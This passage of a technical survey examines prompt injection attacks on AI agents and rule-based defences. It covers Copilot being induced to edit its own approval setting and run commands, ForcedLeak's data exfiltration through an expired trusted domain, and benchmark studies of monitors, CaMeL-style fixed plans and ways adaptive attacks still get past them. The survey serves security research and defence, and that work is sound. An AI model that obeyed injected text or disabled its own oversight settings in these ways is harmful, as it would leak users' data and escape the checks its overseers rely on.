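Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a report by one of the researchers who discovered CVE-2025-53773, describes how injected text in a source file, a web page, an issue or a tool's reply could lead Copilot to change the setting. The change took effect immediately, and Copilot could then run commands on the developer's computer without approval.

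This is outcome (a), a change to the orchestrator's own settings, and it is the clearest published case of a monitor that was not tamperproof. The prompt's code correctly followed its settings, and the file-writing code correctly saved the model's edits to the project. The mistake was to keep the monitor's policy among the files that the monitored agent could edit without approval. As Anderson's rule about exceptions predicts, letting the agent write files without approval made the file-writing code part of the security mechanism, which nobody had designed it to be.

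The researcher reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August. At least two other researchers had found it independently, which suggests it wasn't hard to find once people began looking at what agents could write.

Ideally, according to Embrace The Red, agents would not change any file until a person had approved the edit, as many other editors already require. That would have prevented the attack if the person noticed the changed setting, but developers who approve hundreds of edits a day will probably miss some. Protecting only the settings file would be less of a burden but less effective, because other files in the project folder have similar power. The report's examples include a file that defines tasks to run and some that configure other coding agents. An injected agent could use the latter to loosen the rules for a different agent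 on the same project.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces a post of November 27, 2025, in which a researcher announced a way around the August fix. Microsoft had already fixed this second flaw as CVE-2025-64660. A December report by The Hacker News (2025) attributes it to a different kind of settings file. The report also lists the original flaw in the editors Cursor and Zed and in the coding agent Roo Code. Anthropic responded to a similar finding in Claude Code by adding a security warning.

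A list of protected files blocks only the files its author thought of. The rule that let NaN through in the ScopeGate prototype had the same weakness. It would be safer to keep the approval policy where the agent has no write permission, and to ignore any approval setting in a project folder. Teams could then no longer share such a setting along with their code, but that is arguably an advantage, because a developer may have downloaded the project from a stranger.

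### A trusted domain that anyone could buy

An allowlist can fail even if nobody tampers with it and the code reads it correctly. Salesforce's Agentforce lets employees ask an agent about customer records. Some of these records come from public web forms for prospective customers, so anyone can write text that the agent may later read. The security company Noma found that text submitted through such a form could lead the agent to put customer data into an image address, much as in EchoLeak. Noma called the attack ForcedLeak, and it has a severity score of 9.4.

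Salesforce also restricted images to a list of trusted domains, but one domain on the list had expired. Noma, as quoted by Salesforce Ben, said the data could not have left without this discovery. According to the O'Reilly essay on deterministic checks, the researchers registered the domain for about five dollars. The browser then treated their server as trusted.

In the function *f*(*t*, *u*), the list was part of the trusted input *t*. Its text hadn't changed, but one of the domain names on it had a new owner. Comparing strings can't detect such a change, as with the payout accounts in the framework audit. A domain name refers to whoever currently holds it, so the new owner inherits the trust placed in the old one.

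Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on September 8, and the flaw became public on September 25. Salesforce also recovered the expired domain. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying that the services behind Agentforce would now enforce the list themselves. This is an improvement because the service can stop a bad address before it reaches any browser.

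The repair is still an allowlist, which somebody has to maintain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that each entry applies throughout a customer's Salesforce organisation, not just to its agents. An agent is therefore allowed to send data to a domain that somebody added for another purpose, such as showing pictures in a newsletter. Administrators can also use a wildcard to approve every address under a domain. It would be safer to give agents a separate, shorter list and to check regularly that each domain still belongs to the expected owner.

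The O'Reilly essay presents ForcedLeak as its most instructive example of why agents need deterministic checks on their actions. The example supports that argument less well than the essay suggests, because a deterministic check on the destination was already in place and allowed the request. The essay's design includes lists of permitted destinations, which would have had the same gap unless somebody kept them up to date. ForcedLeak better supports the essay's advice to give agents fewer privileges, because an agent that could read only the record in question could have leaked much less.

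The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Capsule Security found further prompt injection flaws involving public forms in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft have issued patches.

### A click that no person made

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July 2026 case from Manifold Security's research on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when it detects a click, but it did not check whether the user had made that click. Any other extension in the same browser could imitate a click and cause Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or Calendar.

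In this attack, Claude carries out a genuine built-in task, so the attacker doesn't have to deceive it, and training it to resist injections would not help. The fault is in the few lines of code that treat a click as proof of what the user wants. Like Hardy's compiler, Claude for Chrome uses its own access to carry out a request from a party that lacks that access.

The fixed list of tasks limits what the other extension can request, but this offers little protection when the tasks include reading private mail. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude then reads the mail silently. The attack is harder to carry out than EchoLeak, which required only an email, because the user must first have installed a hostile extension.

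Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, describes how instructions that people can't see in Microsoft's Azure DevOps service can steer a coding agent into reading sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

### How common the faults are, and how often attackers use them

None of these reports gives a rate. Wang and colleagues could calculate one for GitHub workflows because they scanned a defined set, but a report about one product has no denominator. Researchers also tend to examine well-known products and those that offer rewards. LangChain paid $4,000 for the serialization flaw, when its largest earlier reward was $125. A product with many published flaws may simply have been examined more closely than its rivals.

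Counting CVE numbers doesn't solve this. In *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft describes a more recent flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot as command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. That description would fit EchoLeak equally well and doesn't show whether a parser, a renderer or an allowlist was at fault. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its servers and published the entry only for transparency. A company that chose not to publish such entries would appear to have a safer product in a count of CVEs.

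It is even harder to find out how often attackers have used these faults. Aim Security and Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by EchoLeak. According to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025), Microsoft listed the first Copilot settings flaw as not exploited. These statements are somewhat reassuring, but such attacks can leave few traces. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. In ShadowLeak, the data was sent from the provider's servers, so a customer's monitoring could have missed it.

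Severity scores estimate how bad an attack would be, not whether one has happened. They also depend on who does the scoring. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. For the two Copilot settings flaws, STAR Labs lists a forecast probability of exploitation within 30 days, about 2.6% for the first and, in *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025), about 0.6% for the second.

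## Controlled experiments on rule-based checks

Most of the faults in deployed systems came from missing or wrong checks. Researchers have also built agents with working checks and measured which attacks still get through. The strictest experiments assume the attacker has already hijacked the model, so the model proposes whatever tool call the attacker wants and only the code between the model and its tools can prevent harm.

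### Four monitors of increasing strictness

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built a test environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools only read things, such as emails, files and web pages. The other seven make changes, such as sending an email, running a command or adjusting an industrial control. In each task, the agent reads content containing an injection meant either to add a tool call or to alter the agent's next one.

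A separate program judges whether an attack has succeeded. It compares what the tools did with what the user's request authorised, and it never consults the defence under test. Aljumaily and colleagues took 33 attack variants that would cause an unauthorised effect if nothing stopped them, and counted how many each of four monitors would admit:

| Monitor | What it checks | Variants admitted |
|---|---|---|
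| Tool allowlist | Whether the agent may use this tool | 27 of 33 |
| Naive argument checks | Whether the values look acceptable as written | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened argument checks | The same, allowing for different ways of writing a value | 6 of 33 |
| Task-bound capabilities | Whether this request authorises this call with these values, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 of 33 |

The tool allowlist stops only attacks that need a tool the agent doesn't have, and most attacks misuse a tool it does have. The naive checks also look at the values passed to the tool, but a tool may treat two differently written values as the same. A check that recognises only one of them misses the other, as Microsoft's filter missed some forms of Markdown in EchoLeak. The hardened checks close most of these gaps. Like ScopeGate, the last monitor compares the call with a list of what is allowed, but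 it draws up a separate list for each task, because an email address that is acceptable in general may not belong in a given request.

The final figure makes the strongest monitor look better than it is, because the monitor and the judging program use the same list of authorised actions. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge this. Outside a test, somebody has to derive that list from a loosely worded request and will sometimes get it wrong. The fall from 18 to 6 is better evidence, since it shows how much depends on careful code.

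### Runs with two real models

Aljumaily and colleagues then ran the tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open-weight models from 2024. Each model went through 156 attack episodes and 78 honest ones with each defence:

| Defence | Attacks carried out, 1.5B | Attacks carried out, 7B | Honest tasks completed, 1.5B | Honest tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
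| Tool allowlist | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Naive argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-bound capabilities | 1.3% | 7.7% | 71% | 99% |

The strongest monitor refused nearly all of the attacker's calls, but it did not make the models harder to fool. With this monitor in place, they still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes. The monitor also helped the smaller model in honest episodes. Without a monitor, that model made unauthorised calls of its own in 40% of these episodes, and refusing them often got it back on task.

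The naive and hardened checks performed about equally here because the attack texts were fixed and the models didn't try different ways of writing a value.

Every attack that passed the strongest monitor came from one task, in which the user wanted a written report on a pressure reading. The agent had permission to write the report, and the injection made the report's content false. The larger model let through 12 attacks. If the 156 episodes were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, each task had 12, so the attack on this task must have worked every time. The 7.7% rate therefore mostly reflects the share of tasks that were of this kind, one in 13, and could be far higher for an agent that mainly writes reports.

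The smaller model let through only two attacks, though the judging program counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase. Neither result shows how often a frontier model would write the false report.

### What the simulation adds

The paper's other results come from a simulation that uses a formula in place of the model. The formula assumes that a model is more likely to obey a stronger attack, and that defences in the prompt weaken as the attacker keeps trying. Tests on the 1.5B model contradicted the first assumption: it obeyed one type of attack half the time and a supposedly stronger type 4% of the time. A detector that held up well on the 7B model cast doubt on the second. The simulated comparisons with prompt defences are therefore weak evidence.

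One simulated case doesn't depend on the formula, because it assumes a fully compromised model that tries every attack in every variant. Against the strongest monitor, this model achieved something unauthorised in 23.1% of episodes but never anything severe. Average harm was 0.69 out of 10, which is the average if every success scores 3, the score for writing a file. The scale rates the tool, not the content, so a false pressure report scores the same as any other unauthorised note. That score seems too low if an engineer is going to act on the report.

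The simulation also included a human reviewer, who at first missed one violation in ten and missed more when tired or pestered. Having the reviewer check actions taken after the model read outside content lowered average harm from 0.69 to 0.26, assuming the software noticed such reading 95% of the time. With no monitor, a compromised model that kept asking always got a severe action approved. Limiting it to one approval request per episode cut its success rate to 17.3%. No real person took part, so these figures illustrate an argument about persistence and don't measure how well people review.

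### Labels that travel with the data

Instead of listing the authorised values for each task, a monitor can ask where a value came from. FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label, trusted or untrusted, follows the least trusted source, as in the method of Rajani and colleagues. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, only the readers they share may read the result:

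readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ann and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a text based on both. Before each tool call, ordinary code applies two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if the choice of action and its arguments depend on trusted data alone.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

The first rule severely limits an ordinary agent, because a single outside email taints everything the model writes afterwards, as in TaintAWI's analysis. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted results in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. The model can ask, for example, to send a variable's contents to the user's manager, and the orchestrator fills them in without the model reading them. A designer can then require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted message text.

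When the next step depends on what an email contains, a second model with no tools reads the email and answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no when asked whether the email requests a meeting. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't use it to pass on an instruction. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this division between two models to a 2023 proposal by Willison.

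Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with them on. The rules also reduced the ordinary agent's count to zero, but both protected agents completed fewer tasks even when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
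| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the first rule forbids. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models would probably lose less.

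AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules on. Costa and colleagues reported zero because they excluded such cases after reading them. In some, the rules had blocked the action. In others, the rules allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message with no link, or the attack changed only some text. So no attack broke the rules, but some still had an effect. For instance, an email could cause the second model to return an empty summary, which FIDES would send to the manager. A stricter rule could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of any outside email.

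### A monitor outside the agent

Monitors that check tool calls can miss what an agent does through scripts it writes and runs, because a script can change files or contact a server without making another tool call. The monitor in *Kairos* avoids this without modifying the agent. The whole agent runs inside a small virtual machine, and a file write looks the same at the virtual machine's edge whether it came from a tool or a script.

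The policy refuses any action that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a web address, match values from a trusted source and the destination is cleared for the data. It holds everything else. Meanwhile, the agent keeps working with a copy of its files or a placeholder reply to a network request. A second model later uses the record of what happened since to decide whether to release the held actions, but it can't overturn a refusal.

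Suppose a setup guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so the policy holds the write. When the script later runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy refuses the request, which gives the second model good reason to discard the script.

With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the monitor reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of honest tasks, compared with 82.7% without the monitor. A strict version, which refused everything the policy would have held, was about as secure but completed only 42.7%. The policy released 83% of actions in honest runs by itself, but refusing the other 17% cut task completion by about half. This is the clearest measurement of how many honest tasks fail when fixed rules make every decision. The full system avoids most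 of these failures by giving some decisions back to a model that reads the attacker's text.

On AgentDyn, a suite of more open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time, compared with 37.8% against an undefended agent. The defense barely reduced task completion when there was no attack. Under attack, the defended agent completed only 37.1% of its users' tasks, while the undefended agent completed 55.5%. Later steps often depended on something the monitor was holding.

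These tests don't show the design's main advantage. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers used an adapter to turn each tool call into an event for the monitor. None of the scripts included an attempt to bypass it. Matching values also has limits. An attacker's value passes if it is identical to a trusted one, and a fully hostile agent could disguise a secret before sending it. The monitor would still receive that request but might not detect the secret in it.

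### Attackers that adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a weak defence look strong. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, therefore used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds, guided only by how often earlier versions had worked. They tested ten defences on five models. The results for GPT-4o-mini include one trained filter, PIGuard, and three systems that restrict the agent's actions:

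| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Removes text that looks like an injection | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Progent | Checks calls against rules that a model drafts | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a planned series of calls, with a model judging departures | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
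| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from untrusted content | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

The filter seemed perfect against the fixed attacks but not against the adaptive ones. Rewriting the attacks made them no more successful against Progent and ROPE, but somewhat more successful against DRIFT, which relies on a model's judgement while the agent runs. CaMeL, which follows a plan fixed in advance, blocked every attack on this model. Where the adaptive attacks have a lower success rate than the fixed ones, the fixed rate is the better guide, because Ma and colleagues required new wording for the adaptive attacks, and a real attacker could reuse the old wording.

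The same method succeeded against the monitor in *Kairos* in 8.8% of cases. These successes came in tasks where the user had told the agent to act on a document, and the second model mistook the document's instructions for the user's. PIGuard also did worst on such tasks. Adaptive attacks beat it 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action entirely to outside content, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything. Progent and DRIFT did much better on these open requests, but partly because their rules often allowed only reading, which also stops the agent from doing what the user asked. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of benign tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent.

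This attacker didn't know which defence it faced. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack specifically for Progent, aimed at the model that updates its rules. It succeeded in 2.6% of cases, no better than the standard attack's 4.2%, but they used only one small model and one attack design. They did not try an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) argues that if the policy is sound, an attacker could do no more than this, even knowing the policy. In its tests, adaptive attacks never succeeded when the policies were correct, but they succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios when a model selected the policy.

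### Assuming a perfect attacker

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls the agent completely, and checks whether any series of calls that the rules permit would achieve the attacker's goal. This avoids the need to find the best injection, and it means that a low attack rate can't be due to a model that happened to resist.

Sapien, a Google system, has a model write rules for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads any outside content. Ordinary code then enforces the rules, which can refer to earlier results. For example, if the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in that list.

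Depending on the model, these rules blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo. A tool allowlist for each task blocked 82.7% to 86.8%. Sapien's agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 honest tasks than unprotected agents did.

The results were much worse on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks for which Tiffany and colleagues wrote attack goals that misuse the tools each task needs. Sapien blocked 64.6% of the 212 attacks and the allowlist blocked 32.4%, so more than a third remained possible even with Sapien. In one attack, the agent has to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire.

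### False content in a permitted action

The hiring summary has the same problem as the pressure report. The user asked for the document, the agent used the right tool and wrote to the right file, and the text is well formed, so the only error is in its meaning. As with the shop's kettle, more argument checking can't help unless the orchestrator has a trusted record that contradicts the text.

Sometimes a designer can have the orchestrator supply the missing fact. It could read the pressure gauge itself and insert the number into the report, which would move that value from *u* to *t*, like the patient number in Quarkslab's demonstration. An attacker could still inject an instruction for the reader to ignore the number. Code can't supply the missing fact for the interview feedback, because the truth is spread over several people's written opinions.

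Sapien can ask a second model a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. This may catch careless falsehoods, and a wrong answer can't permit anything the other rules forbid. But the second model has to read text that an attacker may have written, so Tiffany and colleagues assumed in their security analysis that it always gives the answer the attacker wants.

Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more of the text that agents produce, because a monitor that checks actions does not stop a misleading summary. A person could catch the false pressure report by looking at the gauge, but if someone has to check every reading that way, the agent saves them little work.

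## Controlled experiments on plans fixed in advance

A monitor judges each call after a model has proposed it. The alternative is to decide on the calls before any model reads outside content, so that an injection in that content arrives too late to add a call. This design is the strongest basis for calling an orchestrator immune to injection. The best-known example is CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

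### How CaMeL works

CaMeL divides an agent into three parts:

- The planner is a language model that reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short Python-like program. It never sees an email, a web page or a tool's reply.
- The interpreter is ordinary deterministic code that runs the program and calls the tools. It is the orchestrator.
- The reader is a second language model, with no tools. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, the reader extracts it and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable.

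As with the second model in FIDES, an injection can make the reader's answer wrong but can't pass an instruction to the planner. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, saw "alarmingly little progress" in the preceding two and a half years and thought CaMeL was an exception. Willison originated the two-model design, so he was a sympathetic reviewer.

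Much like FIDES, the interpreter tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, but they are not references of the kind Hardy wanted. Before each tool call, a policy (a small function written for that tool) checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing these policies takes expert knowledge of the domain and that no method derives them automatically. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that the policies apply to one moment at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole run, such as a requirement that every booking eventually lead to a confirmation.

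### One condition and one argument

Suppose a user writes, "If Bob's latest email says the kettles have shipped, pay £200 to the account it gives." The planner might produce this:

```
email = latest_email(sender="Bob")
if reader(email, "Have the kettles shipped?") == "yes":
    pay(account=reader(email, "Which account?"), amount=200)
```

Control-flow integrity means that the plan alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Whatever Bob's email contains, this program makes either no payment or one payment of £200. It can't delete the email or pay twice, because no line does so. In the notation used earlier for the support desk, the planner turns the trusted input *t* into a plan *P*(*t*), and

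*f*(*t*, *u*) = run(*P*(*t*), *u*).

The untrusted content *u* has no effect on the plan *P*(*t*), but it can still affect the result of running it. Here, a false statement that the kettles have shipped triggers the payment too early (branch steering), and a doctored account number sends the money to Mallory.

CaMeL leaves the protection of these two values to its policies. An allowlist of accounts would stop Mallory, as in the earlier invoice example. The condition is harder to protect. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks influence through branches, but it has the same drawback as Rajani and colleagues' method. A policy that required an untainted payment would refuse every payment this plan could make.

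In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that strict tracking stopped all 108 of their false-data attacks. Every other defence they tried, including CaMeL with its ordinary policies, let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of them.

### Plans and interpreters that leak

A planner can also write a plan that lets untrusted content determine which tools are called. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, one of which tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. For that task, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. Nobody altered this plan, so control-flow integrity formally held, but whoever wrote the file could choose among the tools. Two attacks succeeded this way with CaMeL's policies switched off.

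Garby and colleagues also found faults in CaMeL's interpreter. When a branch that depends on secret data changes a variable, the interpreter tags the variable as secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its old value and gets no tag, even though the unchanged value reveals the result of the condition. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer string could also make it count as trusted. A third fault was outside the interpreter, in the loop that retries a failed plan. Each attempt reveals whether a policy blocked it, so repeated attempts could leak a secret bit by bit. All of this code is deterministic, and the tags are reliable only if it is correct.

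### What the plan costs, and what the policies cost

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other groups later measured lower completion rates. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. With policies on, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the runs with either GPT-5.2 or MiMo-v2.5. With policies off, it completed 66.7% with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 benign tasks and let through none of 629 attacks.

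These figures don't refute the original ones, since the models, tasks and software differed, and a rival has little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. The comparison by Garby and colleagues is the most useful because it changes only the policies. Turning them on cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. For banking at least, fixing the plan prevents fairly few tasks from being completed, while protecting the data prevents many.

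That second part adds little measured protection on AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues examined the benchmark's 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan for the honest task would never contain, so the fixed plan normally blocks it without any policy. Only in the other 47 could the plan's own steps serve the attacker. Even in those pairings, attacks on CaMeL without policies succeeded in none of 141 runs with GPT-5.2 and three of 141 with MiMo-v2.5. This is likely because AgentDojo's attacks are mostly written as instructions, which a reader model without tools can't carry out. Choi and colleagues got much worse results because their attacks supply false values instead.

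### Agents that operate a screen

A plan written in advance has to cover whatever the program may meet. This is manageable when tools return an email or a bank balance, but much harder for a computer-use agent, which works by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally takes a new screenshot before every action to decide what to do next.

Foerster and colleagues tested whether a planner could write the entire plan without seeing the screen. In their design, the plan asks a vision model to describe the screen. A further model call compares the description with a state the planner predicted, such as "a browser is open", and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The plans became far larger than those CaMeL writes for AgentDojo:

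| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a reader's answer | 1.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given occasion.

The paper's main result is that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working normally, had solved 109 tasks from OSWorld, a test suite of everyday computer work. With a fixed plan, it solved 62 of those tasks when it had five tries at each, but only 31 (28.4%) on the first try. The first-try figure is closer to what a user would experience, though Claude might not have solved all 109 again even when working normally. The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, but this compares three tries with a plan to one try without.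 On the first try, UI-TARS solved 51 of 339 tasks with a plan and 60 without.

Newer models lose less performance when the plan is fixed in advance. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on a related set of 361 tasks, with up to five tries per task. It completed 51.0% on its own and 38.8% as both planner and reader in the researchers' fixed-plan system, keeping about three quarters of its performance.

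### Steering a screen agent

Outside content can influence the run at each of those 24 branches. Foerster and colleagues placed deceptive content in an advertisement on an otherwise honest web page. The plan included a routine for dismissing cookie notices, and the reader misidentified the advertisement as such a notice. The agent then made the click the plan called for, but on the wrong target, which took it to a site the attacker controlled.

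The tested system left out CaMeL's data policies. Foerster and colleagues say such policies are hard to apply to a screen, because a policy for sending email can check the recipient, but a click has only coordinates. The same click might log in, delete a file or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

They tried two cross-checks instead. One compares the reader's answer with the page's underlying structure, and the other uses a second, independent model to compare the answer with the screenshot.

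| Cross-check | Attacks caught | False alarms on honest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Page structure and second model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

Each check faced a different version of the attack, so the second row doesn't show that adding a model makes detection worse. Ten runs are also too few for precise rates. But few people would leave on a defence that misses around half of the attacks and interrupts roughly one legitimate task in five. A separate attack using an altered image got past even the stricter check when the researchers set that check to tolerate many false alarms. With the second check, the agent also processed 6.57 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for the fixed plan alone.

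The fixed plan still limits what an attacker can gain. According to Foerster and colleagues, one false answer is enough to send the agent to another site or make the task fail. Stealing money requires a plan that already contains a transfer, at least two false answers that fit together, and a user who is logged in at the time. Leaking data requires a plan that both reads and sends something. An attacker cannot add steps to the plan. The risk therefore depends heavily on the task. It is low for an agent that renews library books, but an agent that pays bills already has the payment steps that theft requires.

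### Limits for each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, built a system called COBRA to narrow this gap. Before the run, the planner sets limits on each branch, such as which sites it may contact, which tools it may call and which values it may send. Deterministic code then checks outgoing web requests and tool calls against those limits. Checking requests avoids the problem with clicks, because a request to approve a loan looks different from a request to open a tab. If the task needs a critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA prompts the user for it before starting.

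On the team's own benchmark, attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against the plain two-model design. None succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the plain design's performance on benign tasks. The scoring partly explains the zero, because an attack counts as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that point, and COBRA enforces those same limits. The result is therefore good evidence that the enforcement works, but weaker evidence that the planner chose the right limits.

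Tests on other groups' benchmarks show more clearly what information the limits require. Nineteen attacks in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, tried to send an unauthorised request. When COBRA had only a list of the sites the agent could visit, 14 of the 19 succeeded by misusing a permitted site. When it also had an approved list of each site's operations, it blocked all 19, but few websites publish such a list. Two more WASP attacks changed only the meaning of text that the agent had permission to post, and COBRA's checks can't assess meaning.

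A gap remains when a request omits the value that the plan needs to check. Suppose the plan says to buy an item if the displayed price is at most $50. If the purchase request contains the price, COBRA can compare the real price with the limit and block an $80 charge. If the request contains only an item number, COBRA has no price to compare, and the agent has to rely on a price it read from a screen that may also show an attacker's advertisement.

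### When several agents each have a plan

Many systems have one agent that delegates work to others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a system is safe if every agent runs CaMeL. They built one with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The database contained an injected instruction.

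The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their plans. As its plan specified, the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as the user's instruction, so its planner trusted the injected text and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that if even one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results on, some user request will put that data into another agent's instructions.

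Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of named values, which the planner can refer to but not see. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags as they move between agents.

This restores control-flow integrity for the whole system. Each agent's plan now depends only on trusted instructions, so one can replace every call to another agent with the plan that agent would write, until a single plan remains, fixed by the user's request. The argument assumes that each agent has exactly one parent and that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but multi-CaMeL inherits the missed dependencies that Garby and colleagues found.

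Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, without data policies. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The share of honest tasks completed fell at each step for most models:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, without the tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
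| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL lowered its task completion by about 20 points with no measured gain in security. The attacks were a fixed set, though, and CaMeL might have helped against a better attacker. The repair lowered the attack success rate only from 0.2% to 0.0%, but every attack in that 0.2% was boundary laundering, which the repair is meant to prevent.

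In one published run, the user asked the system to look at two people's websites and send each of them feedback. Under multi-CaMeL, the coordinator's planner wrote compliments into the plan before any agent had opened either site. The messages satisfied noninterference because nothing on the sites, including an injection, could have changed them. That also made them useless as feedback, though Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed.

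### Whether branch steering is subversion

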